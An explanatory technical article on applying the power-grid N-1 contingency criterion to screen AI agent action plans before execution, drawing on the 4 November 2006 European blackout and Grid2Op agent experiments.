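# N-1 contingency screening as a pre-execution check on AI agent action plans

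## The N-1 criterion and how a plan is screened against it

The N-1 criterion is a rule for planning and operating electricity grids. A grid with N components meets the criterion if it would stay within its limits after losing any one of them, whether a line, a transformer or a generator. Operators run the test by computer around the clock. If the grid fails the test, they must act or have a remedy ready, even though nothing has broken yet.

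An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a task by issuing commands to other software. Many agents draw up several commands before running the first. An action plan is an ordered sequence of commands that has been proposed but not yet carried out, such as a list of switching orders for a substation or a script that copies a folder and then deletes the original. Because the plan exists before it runs, it can be put through a pre-execution check, a test that a command or plan must pass before anyone releases it. The most obvious check is to simulate the plan, assuming that every component and every step works as expected, and see whether the result is acceptable. This is a nominal-case check, and grid engineers call the case it tests N-0 or the base case.

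Would running the grid operators' N-1 test on an agent's plan catch failures missed by a check that assumes nothing goes wrong? What properties must a system have for the test to work on it?

Suppose three identical lines run in parallel into a city, and each may carry up to 100 megawatts (MW). Together they import 150 MW, and generators inside the city cover the rest of the demand. One line is due for maintenance. An agent proposes to open that line (disconnect it) and then cut the import to 90 MW by raising output inside the city and lowering it outside. Each step is reasonable alone, but the order is wrong, and a nominal-case check does not reveal the error.

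### The rule and its terms

The N-1 criterion is law in the European Union. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which remains in force in amended form, defines it as the rule that the elements still operating after a contingency can cope with the new situation without violating operational security limits. A contingency is the possible loss of one component. The contingency list is the set of losses that the operator simulates, and the guarantee covers only those losses.

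The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the rules in North America, and its standards bind grid companies in the United States once federal regulators approve them. Under NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, in effect since April 2024, the list of contingencies must include the loss of any generator, transmission circuit, transformer, shunt device (equipment that supports the voltage) or single pole of a high-voltage direct-current link. A separate standard, TPL-001-5.1, governs how the grid is planned years ahead. Most of it became enforceable on 1 July 2023, according to *TPL-001-5.1 Implementation Plan* (2024), a presentation by Texas RE, the body that oversees compliance in Texas. The standard's full text, attached to NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Erratum* (2020), sorts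 events into categories. P0 is the normal system with nothing lost, P1 is the loss of one component from that state, and the higher categories mostly cover rarer and more complicated losses.

A single contingency can include several pieces of equipment, because protective relays sometimes disconnect more than one in response to a single fault. NERC requires planners to simulate the removal of everything that the protection system would disconnect. If a fault on a line also trips the transformer at its end, the line and transformer form one contingency. The N in N-1 is therefore the number of things that can fail as a unit, and listing them correctly requires knowing the relay settings.

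The N-1 criterion also depends on the limits that the system must stay within. A line's rating is the largest flow it may carry, and it is usually set by heat, because a heavily loaded conductor warms up, lengthens and sags towards the ground. Since warming takes time, a line can have a normal rating for continuous use and one or more higher emergency ratings for limited periods. NERC requires flows to stay within normal ratings when nothing has failed, except for overloads that operators can clear in time. After a single loss, flows must stay within emergency ratings. Voltages also have normal and emergency limits.

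The European Commission also sorts grid conditions into states, three of which show what the criterion adds to a nominal-case check. In the normal state, the grid is within its limits and would remain so after any contingency on the list, once the operator has used the available remedies. In the alert state, the grid is within its limits, but at least one listed contingency would break them despite those remedies. In the emergency state, a limit is already broken. A nominal-case check can detect the emergency state but can't distinguish the normal state from the alert state, because those two differ only in what would happen after a contingency.

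European operators must repeat the analysis at least every 15 minutes. NERC's *Transmission Operations* sets a 30-minute interval, and an operator who finds a limit exceeded must start a plan to deal with it.

The criterion is older than any of these texts and grew out of utilities' working practice. The grid needs spare capacity beforehand because overloads can spread from line to line within seconds, well before a person could respond. In the blackout of 9 November 1965 in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, a relay disconnected one of the lines carrying power away from a hydroelectric station at Niagara, the power shifted to the parallel lines, and those tripped in turn. The utilities founded NERC in 1968, and its rules were voluntary at first. Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, two years after another major blackout, and federal regulators certified NERC as the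 responsible body in July 2006.

### Calculating the flows after an outage

Operators cannot send power down a line of their choosing. It spreads over all the available paths according to their electrical properties, and the power flow is the calculation of how it divides, for given generation, demand and connections. For screening, engineers usually start with a simplified version called the DC power flow. (The grid still carries alternating current; the equations merely have the same form as those of a direct-current circuit.) The simplification treats every voltage as having its nominal size, ignores losses, and assumes that the voltage waves at the two ends of a line are only slightly out of step. The flow from point i to point j is then

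f_ij = (θ_i − θ_j) / x_ij

where θ is the phase angle of the voltage, that is, how far its wave runs ahead or behind, and x_ij is the line's reactance, its opposition to changes in current. At each point, the power flowing out over the lines must equal generation there minus demand there. This gives one linear equation per point, and solving them together yields every flow.

Because the equations are linear, engineers can store their solution as a table. Each entry, called a power transfer distribution factor (PTDF), is the fraction of a transfer between two places that travels over a particular line. *Towards Stochastic (N-1)-Secure Redispatch* (Molodchyk, Drögehorn and colleagues, 2025), co-written with staff at the German grid operator 50Hertz, reduces the DC power flow to two equations: total generation equals total demand, and the line flows equal the PTDF table multiplied by the net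 power fed in at each point. In the city example, the three lines are identical, so each has a share of one third and carries 50 MW.

The next task is to remove a line. The software could solve the equations afresh for every contingency, but there is a shortcut. Write PTDF(l,k) for the share of a transfer between the two ends of line k that travels over line l. Now leave line k in the model and add an imaginary transfer of size t between its ends, chosen so that line k carries exactly t. All the power on line k then comes from the imaginary source at one end and disappears into the imaginary sink at the other, and the rest of the grid behaves as if line k were gone. The condition on t is

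f_k + PTDF(k,k) × t = t

which gives t = f_k / (1 − PTDF(k,k)). Line l picks up the share PTDF(l,k) of this transfer, so its flow after the loss of line k is

f_l + LODF(l,k) × f_k, where LODF(l,k) = PTDF(l,k) / (1 − PTDF(k,k)).

The line outage distribution factor (LODF) is the share of line k's flow that moves to line l when line k goes out. *Minimum Bounding Sets for N-1-1 Branch Contingencies Under Thermal and Voltage Limits* (Thacker, 2026) defines it by the same ratio.

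With three identical parallel lines, every PTDF between their ends is 1/3 and the LODF is (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. Losing one line raises the flow on each of the others from 50 to 50 + ½ × 50 = 75 MW. That is below the 100 MW limit, so the grid meets the criterion before the agent acts. With only two lines in service, the PTDF is 1/2 and the LODF is 1, so losing one line shifts all of its flow to the other. If a line is the only connection between two parts of a grid, the power has no other path, so PTDF(k,k) equals 1 and the formula divides by zero. The software has to treat that loss separately, as a split of the network.

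These factors depend on the grid's connections and the reactances of its lines, not on how much power is flowing. An operator can keep using the same table after a redispatch, which changes how much each generator produces to relieve lines. The table becomes out of date after a topology action, which changes the connections at a substation to redirect flow, or after a line is opened for maintenance. The first step of the agent's plan doubles the relevant factor from ½ to 1. A check using the old table would predict 75 + ½ × 75 = 112.5 MW after a further loss, but the true flow would be 150 MW.

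A grid of 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible line outages, and each leaves 999 lines to check, which makes 999,000 flows to compare with ratings. Once the factors are known, calculating each flow takes one multiplication and one addition. The steps that follow take more computation, so engineers rank the outages and start with the worst. Thacker traces the selection algorithms back to the 1970s and 1980s, and Molodchyk and colleagues describe a recent example. For each outage, their software lists the lines that would exceed their limits and by how much. It picks the outage with the largest single violation, adds the corresponding limits to the redispatch problem, solves that problem again and repeats the screening until no outage causes a violation. The screening includes the case with no outage. Redispatch cost €2.9 billion in Germany in 2024.

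The worst cases then go through a full AC power flow, which also calculates voltages and must be solved by repeated approximation. The difference matters most near a limit. Suppose the DC calculation puts 90 MW on a line that may carry 100. Alternating current also involves reactive power, which swings back and forth without delivering energy but still takes up capacity. If the line also carries 50 units of reactive power, the total loading is √(90² + 50²), or about 103, and the line is over its limit. A careful screen therefore sends near misses to the AC calculation along with the clear violations. Thacker says explicitly that the paper's results are exact for the linear models but give only a partial answer for the AC equations.

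### Preventive and corrective security

Whether an overload counts as a failure depends on what the operator may do after the outage. Preventive security requires the grid to stay within its limits after the outage without further action. Corrective security allows a temporary overload if a planned action brings the grid back within its limits before equipment is damaged.

Both sets of rules allow corrective remedies. The European Commission lets flows rise to "transitory admissible overloads" after a contingency if the operator has prepared remedies that fit into the permitted time. If the operator might not manage this in time, or if the disturbance could spread to neighbouring grids, the operator must apply the remedy before the outage. NERC likewise lets planners count on redispatch and configuration changes that operators can complete within the rating's time limit.

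In the city example, losing a second line after the agent's first step would put 150 MW on the last one. Under generous assumptions, this line could carry 160 MW for 15 minutes and the city's generators could add 60 MW in ten. The import would then fall to 90 MW within the 15 minutes, and the state would pass a corrective test but fail a preventive one. If the line's emergency rating were 120 MW, the state would fail both tests, because NERC does not allow the flow after a contingency to exceed the highest emergency rating, even briefly.

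A plan that passes only the corrective test depends on an unwritten step, which is to raise generation within ten minutes if a line fails. A person or automatic device must be ready to do this, and the remedy can itself go wrong. The European Commission tells operators to weigh this risk when they choose remedies, including the risk that switching causes a short circuit. The preventive test is the safer default for an agent's plan because it does not rely on anyone being there to respond. It is also the test that applies to the lines in the example, because they have no emergency rating.

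### Screening every intermediate state

The table gives the flows for the agent's plan and for the same two steps in reverse order.

| State | Lines in service | Import (MW) | Flow per line (MW) | Flow per remaining line after one more loss (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 150 | 50 | 75 |
| Agent's order, after opening the line | 2 | 150 | 75 | **150** |
| Agent's order, after cutting the import | 2 | 90 | 45 | 90 |
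| Reverse order, after cutting the import | 3 | 90 | 30 | 45 |
| Reverse order, after opening the line | 2 | 90 | 45 | 90 |

A nominal-case check compares the fourth column with the 100 MW rating and finds no violation, even if it is run at every step. An N-1 check of the end state alone also passes the plan, because the last column shows 90 MW there. Only an N-1 check after the first step finds the 150 MW. The reverse order does the same work, reaches the same end state and passes the N-1 check after every step.

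With n identical parallel lines, each rated R, the nominal import limit is n × R and the N-1 limit is (n − 1) × R. Opening one line lowers the N-1 limit from 200 to 100 MW, and the agent's plan does this while the import is still 150 MW.

Checking the starting state also can't replace a check after the first step. Deliberately opening a line removes a component just as a failure would, so one further loss leaves the grid two components short of where it began. Engineers call a similar problem N-1-1, in which a period of adjustment separates the first loss from the second. Thacker shows that the effects of single outages can be a poor guide to the effect of both together. In a small network with four connection points, neither of two outages alone changes the flow on a certain line, but together they raise it from 1.7 to 30.0 MW. If an agent deliberately opened the first of the two lines,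 single-outage results from the starting state would not show what losing the second would do.

The cost of doing it properly is easy to count. After each step the check needs one calculation with nothing lost and one for each contingency:

number of calculations = steps × (contingencies + 1)

The agent's two-step plan, with three lines on the contingency list, needs 2 × (3 + 1) = 8 calculations. Two of the eight are redundant, because a line that is already open cannot fail again. A ten-step plan on a grid with 5,000 listed contingencies needs 50,010 calculations, compared with 10 for a nominal-case check of every step and 5,001 for an N-1 check of the end state. Screening with the DC model keeps this manageable, though the factors need updating whenever a step changes the connections. These calculations are enough only if someone has recently screened the starting state, as grid operators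 routinely do.

The screen checks only the states at the start and end of each step, although generators take minutes to change their output and the import falls gradually from 150 to 90 MW. In the DC model, these two checks are enough as long as the connections stay the same and the generators move steadily towards their targets. Every flow then changes linearly, with or without an outage, and stays between its starting and ending values, so if both states pass, the states between them pass too. This is not guaranteed under the full AC equations.

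When a plan fails, the same steps in a different order may pass. If each step has the same effect whenever it happens, the state of the grid depends only on which steps are complete. Five steps give 2⁵ = 32 such combinations, including the start, compared with 120 possible orders. The check can screen each combination once and then look for an order in which every combination passes.

A serious objection to this screening is that the European Commission's grid rules exempt operators from the N-1 criterion during switching sequences and while they prepare and activate a remedy. A European operator may therefore legally pass through the same intermediate state that makes the agent's plan fail the screen. The exemption makes sense if the exposure is short. Suppose each line fails about once a year. With two lines in service for five minutes, the chance of losing either in that time is about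 1 in 53,000, and delaying urgent work to avoid that risk could easily do more harm than good.

That argument depends on the exposure lasting only five minutes. An agent may stop between two steps because a command returns an error, a tool times out or a person has to approve the next action. If it stops for eight hours, the chance rises to about 1 in 550, and no one can tell from the plan beforehand how long the stop will be. Where a safe order exists, choosing it takes a few extra calculations. Where none exists, a person could reasonably accept a brief exposure, but should do so knowingly and with a limit on its length. The requirement for agents' plans should therefore be stricter than the European one, with every intermediate state screened and a reason given for any exception.

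### What the test presupposes

The calculation works for the city because of four conditions that a grid largely meets and that other systems may not.

Screening requires a way to predict the state that a command or a loss will produce. Grid operators do this mostly by applying the laws of electricity to constant measurements, and the European Commission requires them to keep their real-time data accurate enough for the power-flow calculation to reach a solution. The accuracy of the prediction still depends on its inputs. Molodchyk and colleagues point out that redispatch planning currently treats forecasts of generation and demand as certain, and that operators then have to adjust by hand as the real flows emerge.

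Simulating a plan's outcome is not enough to pass or reject the plan; the predicted state must also be compared with set limits. For example, a predicted flow of 150 MW fails the check if the line's limit is 100 MW. European operators must specify limits for every element of their grid, covering at least voltage, short-circuit current and thermal load.

Screening also requires a list of components that can fail. A grid company knows what equipment it owns, and the European rules add outside equipment if its outage would change flows or voltages on the company's own grid by more than a set amount. An agent's plan for some other system comes with no such list. Even on a grid, an equipment list omits the plan's commands, any of which can fail to have its intended effect while the later ones still run (a step failure).

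Finally, the criterion depends on failures mostly coming one at a time. A grid with a thousand components has a thousand possible single losses but 499,500 possible pairs, and the criterion leaves nearly all the pairs untested. This is justified by the time operators have between failures. After a loss, the European Commission requires them to return the grid to the normal state as soon as possible, so that it can withstand the next one. In a common-cause failure, several components fail together for one reason and operators don't have that time, so both the European and the American rules add selected cases of this kind to the single losses.

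## The German line switching of 4 November 2006

In November 2006 the German grid company E.ON Netz carried out a short switching plan after checking its final version only for the nominal case, without an N-1 calculation. The continental European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. People wrote the plan and carried it out, but it had the same form as an AI agent's action plan. Investigators later ran the missing calculation, so there is direct evidence of what it would have shown.

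The fullest account is the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, which UCTE, the association of continental European grid operators, published in January 2007. Its investigators used data from the companies without auditing it.

### The plan and how it ran

A shipyard on the river Ems wanted to take a new cruise ship, the Norwegian Pearl, down to the North Sea. The ship was too tall to pass safely under the live 380-kilovolt line between Conneforde and Diele, so E.ON had to switch off both circuits. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, counted 14 such disconnections since 1995 in its *Bericht über die Systemstörung im deutschen und europäischen Verbundsystem* (2007).

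The shipyard first asked for the switching to take place at 01:00 on 5 November. E.ON analysed it with standard planning data, found no violation of the N-1 criterion and gave provisional approval on 27 October. Two neighbouring operators, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, ran N-1 calculations on their own grids and found them heavily loaded but secure. On 3 November the shipyard asked to move the switching three hours earlier, to 22:00 on 4 November, and E.ON agreed. E.ON told RWE and TenneT about the change at around 19:00 on 4 November.

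At 21:29 E.ON calculated what the power flow would be with the Conneforde-Diele line switched off and found that it would break no limits. Staff then assumed, without calculating, that the grid would also meet the N-1 criterion. They switched off the first circuit at 21:38 and the second at 21:39.

The power moved to lines further south. Flow on the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line, which joins E.ON's grid to RWE's, rose by more than 600 MW to over 1,200 MW. Two other E.ON lines, Elsen-Bechterdissen and Elsen-Twistetal, set off alarms at once. E.ON's internal rules allowed a temporary overload of 25%, so staff saw no need to act. At 21:41 RWE told them that its warning value for the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line was about 1,800 amperes (A). The line was then carrying about 1,780 A, according to Bundesnetzagentur. A minute later, E.ON gave the shipyard clearance to move the ship.

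Soon after 22:00 the flow on the line began to climb again. By 22:07 the current had reached about 1,900 A, and RWE asked E.ON to intervene urgently. E.ON's staff decided to couple two busbars at Landesbergen, the conductors to which the substation's lines connect. They expected this to lower the current by about 80 A, but they did not simulate it, and in the rush they did not consult RWE. They closed the coupling at 22:10:11. The current rose instead, and two seconds later the relay at RWE's end disconnected the line.

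Other lines overloaded and tripped in turn. Fifteen seconds after the first trip, the grid had split into western, north-eastern and south-eastern areas. The western area lost about 9,000 MW of imports, and its frequency fell from 50 to about 49 hertz. Automatic devices cut off about 16,000 MW of demand there, which prevented a complete collapse. Operators reconnected the three areas in 38 minutes and restored normal conditions in less than two hours.

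### A nominal-case check taken as sufficient

E.ON's calculation at 21:29 checked the state that the plan would produce in the nominal case. It was sound within that scope, and E.ON reported that the real flows after the switching were close to the calculated ones.

To find out what an N-1 check would have shown, UCTE used a snapshot of the whole European grid from 21:30, removed the Conneforde-Diele line and simulated further losses. Losing either of the two Elsen lines would have pushed the current on the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line above 2,100 A, and RWE's relay would have disconnected it immediately. The snapshot was from eight minutes before the switching, so with the same data E.ON could have run the calculation before it opened the line.

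An N-1 screen would therefore have rejected the plan at this point, but a rejection might not have stopped the dispatchers. E.ON's rules already required them to check the N-1 criterion before opening the line, and they relied on their judgement instead. Their equipment made it easy to skip the calculation, because they had to start it by hand, choose one component to remove and another to inspect, and work through the cases one by one. Other German operators generally ran it automatically, usually every 15 minutes. Bundesnetzagentur added that even a calculation that reports a violation is useless if staff overlook or misjudge the result. A pre-execution check on an agent can avoid both weaknesses, because the software that passes commands to the grid can hold them back until the screen has run and the plan has passed.

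### Data from the neighbouring operator

Whether E.ON's screen would have detected this overload depends on the limits it used. The Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line had a lower trip setting at RWE's end than at E.ON's.

| Limit on the same line (A) | E.ON's end, Landesbergen | RWE's end, Wehrendorf |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous thermal limit | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Main warning value | 2,000 | 1,795 |
| Highest accepted current | 2,550, for up to one hour | 1,995 |
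| Relay disconnects the line | 3,000 | 2,100 |

If the loss of an Elsen line had put 2,300 A on this line, it would have been an overload with up to an hour to correct it by E.ON's figures, and the plan could have passed a corrective test. With RWE's settings, the line would have tripped at once. E.ON said that its dispatchers did not know these settings, although RWE had sent them to the company in writing in September 2003 and mentioned them again by telephone on the evening of 4 November 2006. The Bundesnetzagentur could not explain why the control room failed to use them in time.

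The line that started the blackout could have met E.ON's own limits, but those limits would probably still have been enough to reject the plan because of other lines. UCTE also found heavily loaded double-circuit lines elsewhere in E.ON's grid where losing one circuit would have overloaded the other, in some cases by more than the 25% that E.ON tolerated.

RWE ran an N-1 calculation at 21:30 with the Conneforde-Diele line removed, and its grid passed. The calculation included the loss of the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line, which RWE's grid could survive, but not the dangerous contingencies, which were losses of lines inside E.ON's grid, such as the two at Elsen. The European rules of the time did not specify how much of a neighbour's grid an operator had to include. RWE knew the relay setting but had not checked those contingencies, while E.ON operated the lines concerned but its staff did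 not know the setting. TenneT had also confirmed that its own grid was secure, but these separate checks did not establish that the grid as a whole was secure.

To screen the switching adequately, E.ON would have needed three kinds of data from RWE: the relay settings at RWE's end of each shared line, the current connections and flows in the nearby part of RWE's grid, and the components there whose loss would shift power onto E.ON's lines. RWE needed the same data from E.ON. When an agent controls only part of a system, checking its plan likewise requires collecting such data from the other owners and running one calculation, because asking each owner whether its own part is safe is not enough.

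### A check made for a different night

The October checks applied to the conditions planned for a particular night, including reduced trade. E.ON and TenneT had agreed to lower the capacity for exports from E.ON's grid to the Netherlands by 350 MW from midnight to 06:00 on 5 November. Moving the switching to 22:00 put it before the reduction began. The operators could not move the reduction as well, because the auction rules fixed the next day's capacity at 08:00 and the shipyard's request came at about noon.

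The information E.ON sent to other operators was also out of date. On the evening of 3 November, it distributed a forecast for the next day that still showed the Conneforde-Diele line in service. Other operators could use this forecast in their own security calculations.

Accounts differ on what E.ON checked when it agreed to the earlier time. UCTE's *Interim Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* mentions a new analysis that found no N-1 violation. The final report repeats this in its account of the planning, but its chapter on causes describes only an estimate based on experience. Bundesnetzagentur, which had questioned the company directly, found that E.ON ran neither an N-1 calculation nor any other simulation that day. The later findings are more credible. According to the regulator, E.ON thought the earlier time was safer because it expected higher demand and less wind power,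 and so less power flowing from east to west. This was reasonable, but it did not account for the fact that exports would no longer be reduced.

The 350 MW reduction could have kept the current on the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line just below RWE's warning value at 22:07. UCTE estimated that a 340 MW increase in flows from Germany to the Netherlands after 22:00 added about 70 MW to the line. At the same ratio, a 350 MW decrease would have removed about 72 MW, or roughly 115 A, lowering the current from 1,900 A to about 1,785 A. This estimate is rough because lowering the capacity available for trade does not always lower the actual flow by the same amount.

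The plan passed its N-1 screen in October, so only a new screen for the new time, using that evening's export schedules and an updated forecast from each neighbour, could have caught the problem. The remedy is to store the conditions of a check with its result: the period it covers, the equipment out of service, and the schedules and forecasts it used. If any of these changes, the plan loses its approval until someone screens it again. The same rule should apply to an agent's plan that waits overnight for a person's approval.

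Even a fresh screen at 21:30 had to cover the hours after the switching, because the line usually stays off for two to four hours when a ship passes. Between 22:02 and 22:10 the flow to Wehrendorf rose by about 130 MW, or some 210 A, mostly because exchanges between countries and the output of power stations changed around the hour. UCTE considered such changes normal for that time of the evening. When a plan weakens a system for hours, the screen should test the weakened state against the forecast for the whole period, or leave a margin for ordinary changes.

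### A remedy that nobody simulated

The busbar coupling was an improvised change to the grid's topology. Using a snapshot from 22:00, UCTE calculated that it would raise the current on the Landesbergen-Wehrendorf line by 67 A, whereas staff had expected it to fall by 80 A. ERGEG, the European energy regulators' group, reported in *The lessons to be learned from the large disturbance* (2007) that staff had relied on a rule of thumb that a more closely connected grid spreads power more evenly. The rule often holds, but it failed at this substation that evening.

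An N-1 screen would have caught the mistake, but so would a nominal-case check, which would have shown the current rising. The coupling is therefore evidence for simulating every step, including emergency steps, but not specifically for the N-1 criterion. E.ON needed mostly its own data, on the layout of its substation and the flows through it. It also needed the trip setting from RWE to know how close the line was to tripping.

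UCTE did not count the coupling as a cause of the disturbance, because the grid was already insecure. E.ON had about three minutes between RWE's urgent call and the coupling, and redispatch would have taken at least 15. The practical time to test remedies was therefore before 21:38, while the line was still in service. Staff could have simulated the coupling then, found that it made things worse, and arranged a redispatch in advance.

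E.ON could also have reversed the plan. ERGEG noted that there would have been enough time to reconnect the line over the Ems. This would have been simplest before 21:42, when E.ON cleared the ship to leave, three minutes after the first alarms. Screening the intermediate state before giving that clearance would have revealed the violation while the ship was still behind the lock gate.

### What the investigators recommended

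UCTE recommended that its rules define which parts of neighbouring grids an operator must include in its analysis, and that operators simulate contingencies outside their own areas. It also wanted to make regular N-1 calculations mandatory and link them to the alarm system, and it wanted operators to simulate remedies numerically in advance. A shared information platform would let every operator see the state of the whole European grid in real time.

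Bundesnetzagentur told E.ON to modernise its control centre and recommended that all German operators run an automatic N-1 calculation at least every 15 minutes. European law now requires the same interval. Operators were also to compare relay settings on shared lines, keep the up-to-date values available in their control rooms, and tell their neighbours as soon as they had decided the time of a switching. ERGEG asked for legally binding security rules across Europe and for models that contain the exact relay settings.

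A calculation every 15 minutes would have helped, but it is not a pre-execution check. If E.ON's system had run one just before 21:38 on the grid as it then stood, the next might have come almost 15 minutes later, after the line was open and the ship had been cleared to leave. ERGEG called for a formal procedure that would require specific calculations before and after every planned line opening. This is closer to what an agent's plan needs, because the proposed command triggers the check.

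## Simulated grid agents with and without an N-1 check

Researchers can rerun the same events on a simulated grid with and without an N-1 check, which is impossible for a real event such as the blackout of 4 November 2006. They give two agents the same demand, generation and line failures, and let only one calculate what an outage would do. These experiments are the most direct way to measure what the N-1 criterion adds to a nominal-case check.

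Most simulated grid agents run in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator that the French grid operator RTE provides for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes how it works. The simulation advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the agent receives the state of the grid and either issues a command or does nothing. A line that stays above its rating for too long, normally three steps, disconnects. The run ends if a generator or consumer loses its connection or the grid splits.

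The agents in these experiments rely mainly on topology actions. Every substation in the simulator has two busbars, and each line, generator and load there connects to one of them. Power passes only between elements on the same busbar. Moving a line to the other busbar costs almost nothing, whereas redispatch is expensive. The many options make choosing difficult, and their number roughly doubles with each additional element at a substation. A standard test grid with 14 substations has 178 such actions, and one with 118 substations has 72,957.

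An agent can also use Grid2Op to forecast the next step under a given action before taking it. This forecast checks the nominal case, and repeating it with each listed line disconnected in turn makes it an N-1 check. The basic rules don't reward this extra work, and van der Sar and colleagues describe them as an N-0 setting. Some versions therefore add an opponent, a program that disconnects lines at random during the run.

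### Fourteen substations

*Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) compares two rule-based agents on a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Neither agent acts until some line reaches 97% of its rating. One, the greedy agent, then simulates every available action and picks the one that results in the lowest maximum line loading.

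The N-1 agent starts with the same simulations and drops every action that would leave a line at or above 100%. For each remaining action a, it simulates the loss of each listed line l and records the worst result:

ρ_N-1(a) = the maximum, over all listed lines l, of ρ_max(a, l)

Here ρ_max(a, l) is the loading of the most heavily loaded line after action a and the loss of line l. The agent picks the action with the lowest ρ_N-1. If a simulated outage would end the run immediately, ρ_N-1 is set to infinity for that action. If ρ_N-1 is infinite for every action, the agent chooses the same way as the greedy agent.

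Suppose one action lowers the highest line loading to 80%, but the worst single outage would then push a line to 130%. Another action lowers the highest loading only to 92%, but it would rise to just 98% after the worst outage. The greedy agent chooses the first action, and the N-1 agent chooses the second.

With no outages, the greedy agent completed 99.73% of the roughly 27,900 simulated days, failing on about 75, and the N-1 agent completed all of them. The gap was much larger when the opponent removed a random line for four hours, twice a day. The greedy agent then completed 81.79% of days and the N-1 agent 92.39%. Repeating the test with five sets of random outages changed these averages by about one percentage point.

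The gain came with more switching. On the intact grid, the N-1 agent took 51,716 actions, about twice the greedy agent's 25,843. According to de Jong and colleagues, the N-1 agent more often chose actions that left a line above the 97% threshold, so it had to act again at the next step. On a real grid, each extra switching operation is another command that can fail, and the percentage of completed days does not measure that risk.

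The greedy agent took over from the N-1 agent whenever the opponent had a line out, so both competitors followed the same rule for about eight hours of each day. The ten-point gain must therefore come from the state in which the N-1 agent left the grid before a line failed. This is the preventive benefit that the N-1 criterion is meant to provide. The experiment gives no evidence about screening for a second loss while the first line is still out, which is the situation E.ON's dispatchers created when they opened the line over the Ems.

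The contingency list also favoured the N-1 agent. De Jong and colleagues left off the lines whose loss the greedy agent could almost never manage, and one line whose removal makes the grid invalid from the start. The opponent attacked only six lines, all on the list and chosen from a group whose loss the greedy agent could handle on more than 96% of days. The result therefore shows how well the agent prepares for outages it has screened and the grid can survive. An outage from outside the list could have ended the simulated day for either agent.

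### A neural network as the proposer

An agent that searches every action has no separate plan to check. The second half of the experiment is closer to a pre-execution check, because a neural network proposes one action and other software decides what to do with it. De Jong and colleagues trained the network to copy the N-1 agent's choices when the grid was intact and the greedy agent's choices when a line was out. They then tested it alone and with three kinds of supervision. The table gives the results under random outages, with the rule-based agents for comparison.

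| Agent | What happens before an action runs | Days completed (%) | Mean decision time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | 46.57 | – |
| Greedy | Picks lowest nominal loading | 81.79 | 677 |
| N-1 | Picks lowest loading after the worst listed outage | 92.39 | 4,700 |
| Network alone | No check | 86.33 | 0.6 |
| Network, nominal check | Blocks an action that would create or worsen an overload | 89.62 | 11 |
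| Network, nominal check, greedy fallback | Greedy agent takes over once a line is overloaded | 93.76 | 33 |
| Network, nominal check, N-1 fallback | N-1 agent takes over once a line is overloaded | 95.17 | 93 |

Checking the proposals in the nominal case added 3.3 points, and handing overloads to the greedy agent added another 4.1. Handing them to the N-1 agent instead added only 1.4 more, but this removed more than a fifth of the remaining failures.

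The last step is small partly because the N-1 calculation ran only when a line was already overloaded and no outage was in progress. At other times, the network's proposals had to pass only a nominal-case check, so an action that kept every line at 95% but left no margin for an outage would have passed.

The network also learned some of the N-1 agent's preferences in training. Without any check, it completed more days than the greedy agent, which simulated every option. With the greedy fallback, it did slightly better than the N-1 agent it had learned from and decided about 140 times faster. De Jong and colleagues suspect that the network favours common actions, which work in many grid states and are therefore more robust. The benefit of an N-1 check depends on how the proposing agent was trained, and an agent whose training involved no N-1 calculations would probably benefit more than this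 one.

### Larger grids and smaller gains

*Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment on a 36-substation grid. The baseline was a rule-based agent that could choose from 208 actions. A second version also had 300 actions selected beforehand by an N-1 search, and it tried those first. The competition's score is 0 for an agent that does nothing, 80 for one that completes every scenario, and up to 100 for one that also keeps costs down. Over 30 random seeds, the mean score rose from 38.44 to 41.88 with the added actions (p = 0.0022).

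This result is hard to interpret because the improved agent had more than twice as many actions to choose from, and adding any 300 sensible actions might have produced some of the gain. Another change had a larger effect. When Lehna and colleagues also let the agent return the substations to their original layout in quiet periods, the score rose by a further seven points, to 48.90.

The gain nearly disappears on the 118-substation grid. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues trained a neural network to rank 2,030 actions. Their standard agent works down the ranking and takes the first action that brings every line's loading below 90% in a nominal simulation. The N-1 variant simulates the ten highest-ranked actions with and without single-line failures and picks the one with the lowest worst-case loading. If all the N-1 simulations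 show overloads, it picks the action with the lowest nominal loading.

| Result over 20 seeds | Standard agent | With N-1 re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score (standard deviation) | 43.84 (3.60) | 44.43 (3.27) |
| Median score | 43.96 | 43.49 |
| Median survival, out of 2,016 steps | 1,293 | 1,299 |
| Median survival, taking a median for each scenario first | 1,479 | 1,566 |

The mean score rose by 0.59 while the median fell by 0.47. Median survival rose by six steps, or half an hour in a simulated week, though the other survival measure rose by about seven hours. Hassouna and colleagues present the N-1 variant as their best agent, but their significance tests compare it with four other agents and not with the standard one. From the published means and standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the two agents' means is roughly √((3.60² + 3.27²) / 20), or 1.09, so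 the gain in mean score is about half a standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, more than half the time. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a benefit, though it could also have missed a real gain of two points.

The two variants also differ in more than the N-1 calculation. The standard agent accepts the first adequate action and does nothing if it finds none, while the N-1 variant compares ten actions and can act even when none brings the loading below 90%. A fairer control would re-rank the same ten actions by nominal loading.

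The same idea halved the failures on the 14-substation grid but had little effect on the 118-substation grid, partly because the benefit depends on how many failures outages cause. On the 14-substation grid, the greedy agent almost never failed until the opponent appeared, so nearly all its failures were of a kind that N-1 preparation might prevent. On the 118-substation grid, the agents had to survive a whole week without a daily reset, and typically failed well before the end. If many of those failures came from ordinary congestion that no topology action could relieve, better preparation for outages would not have helped.

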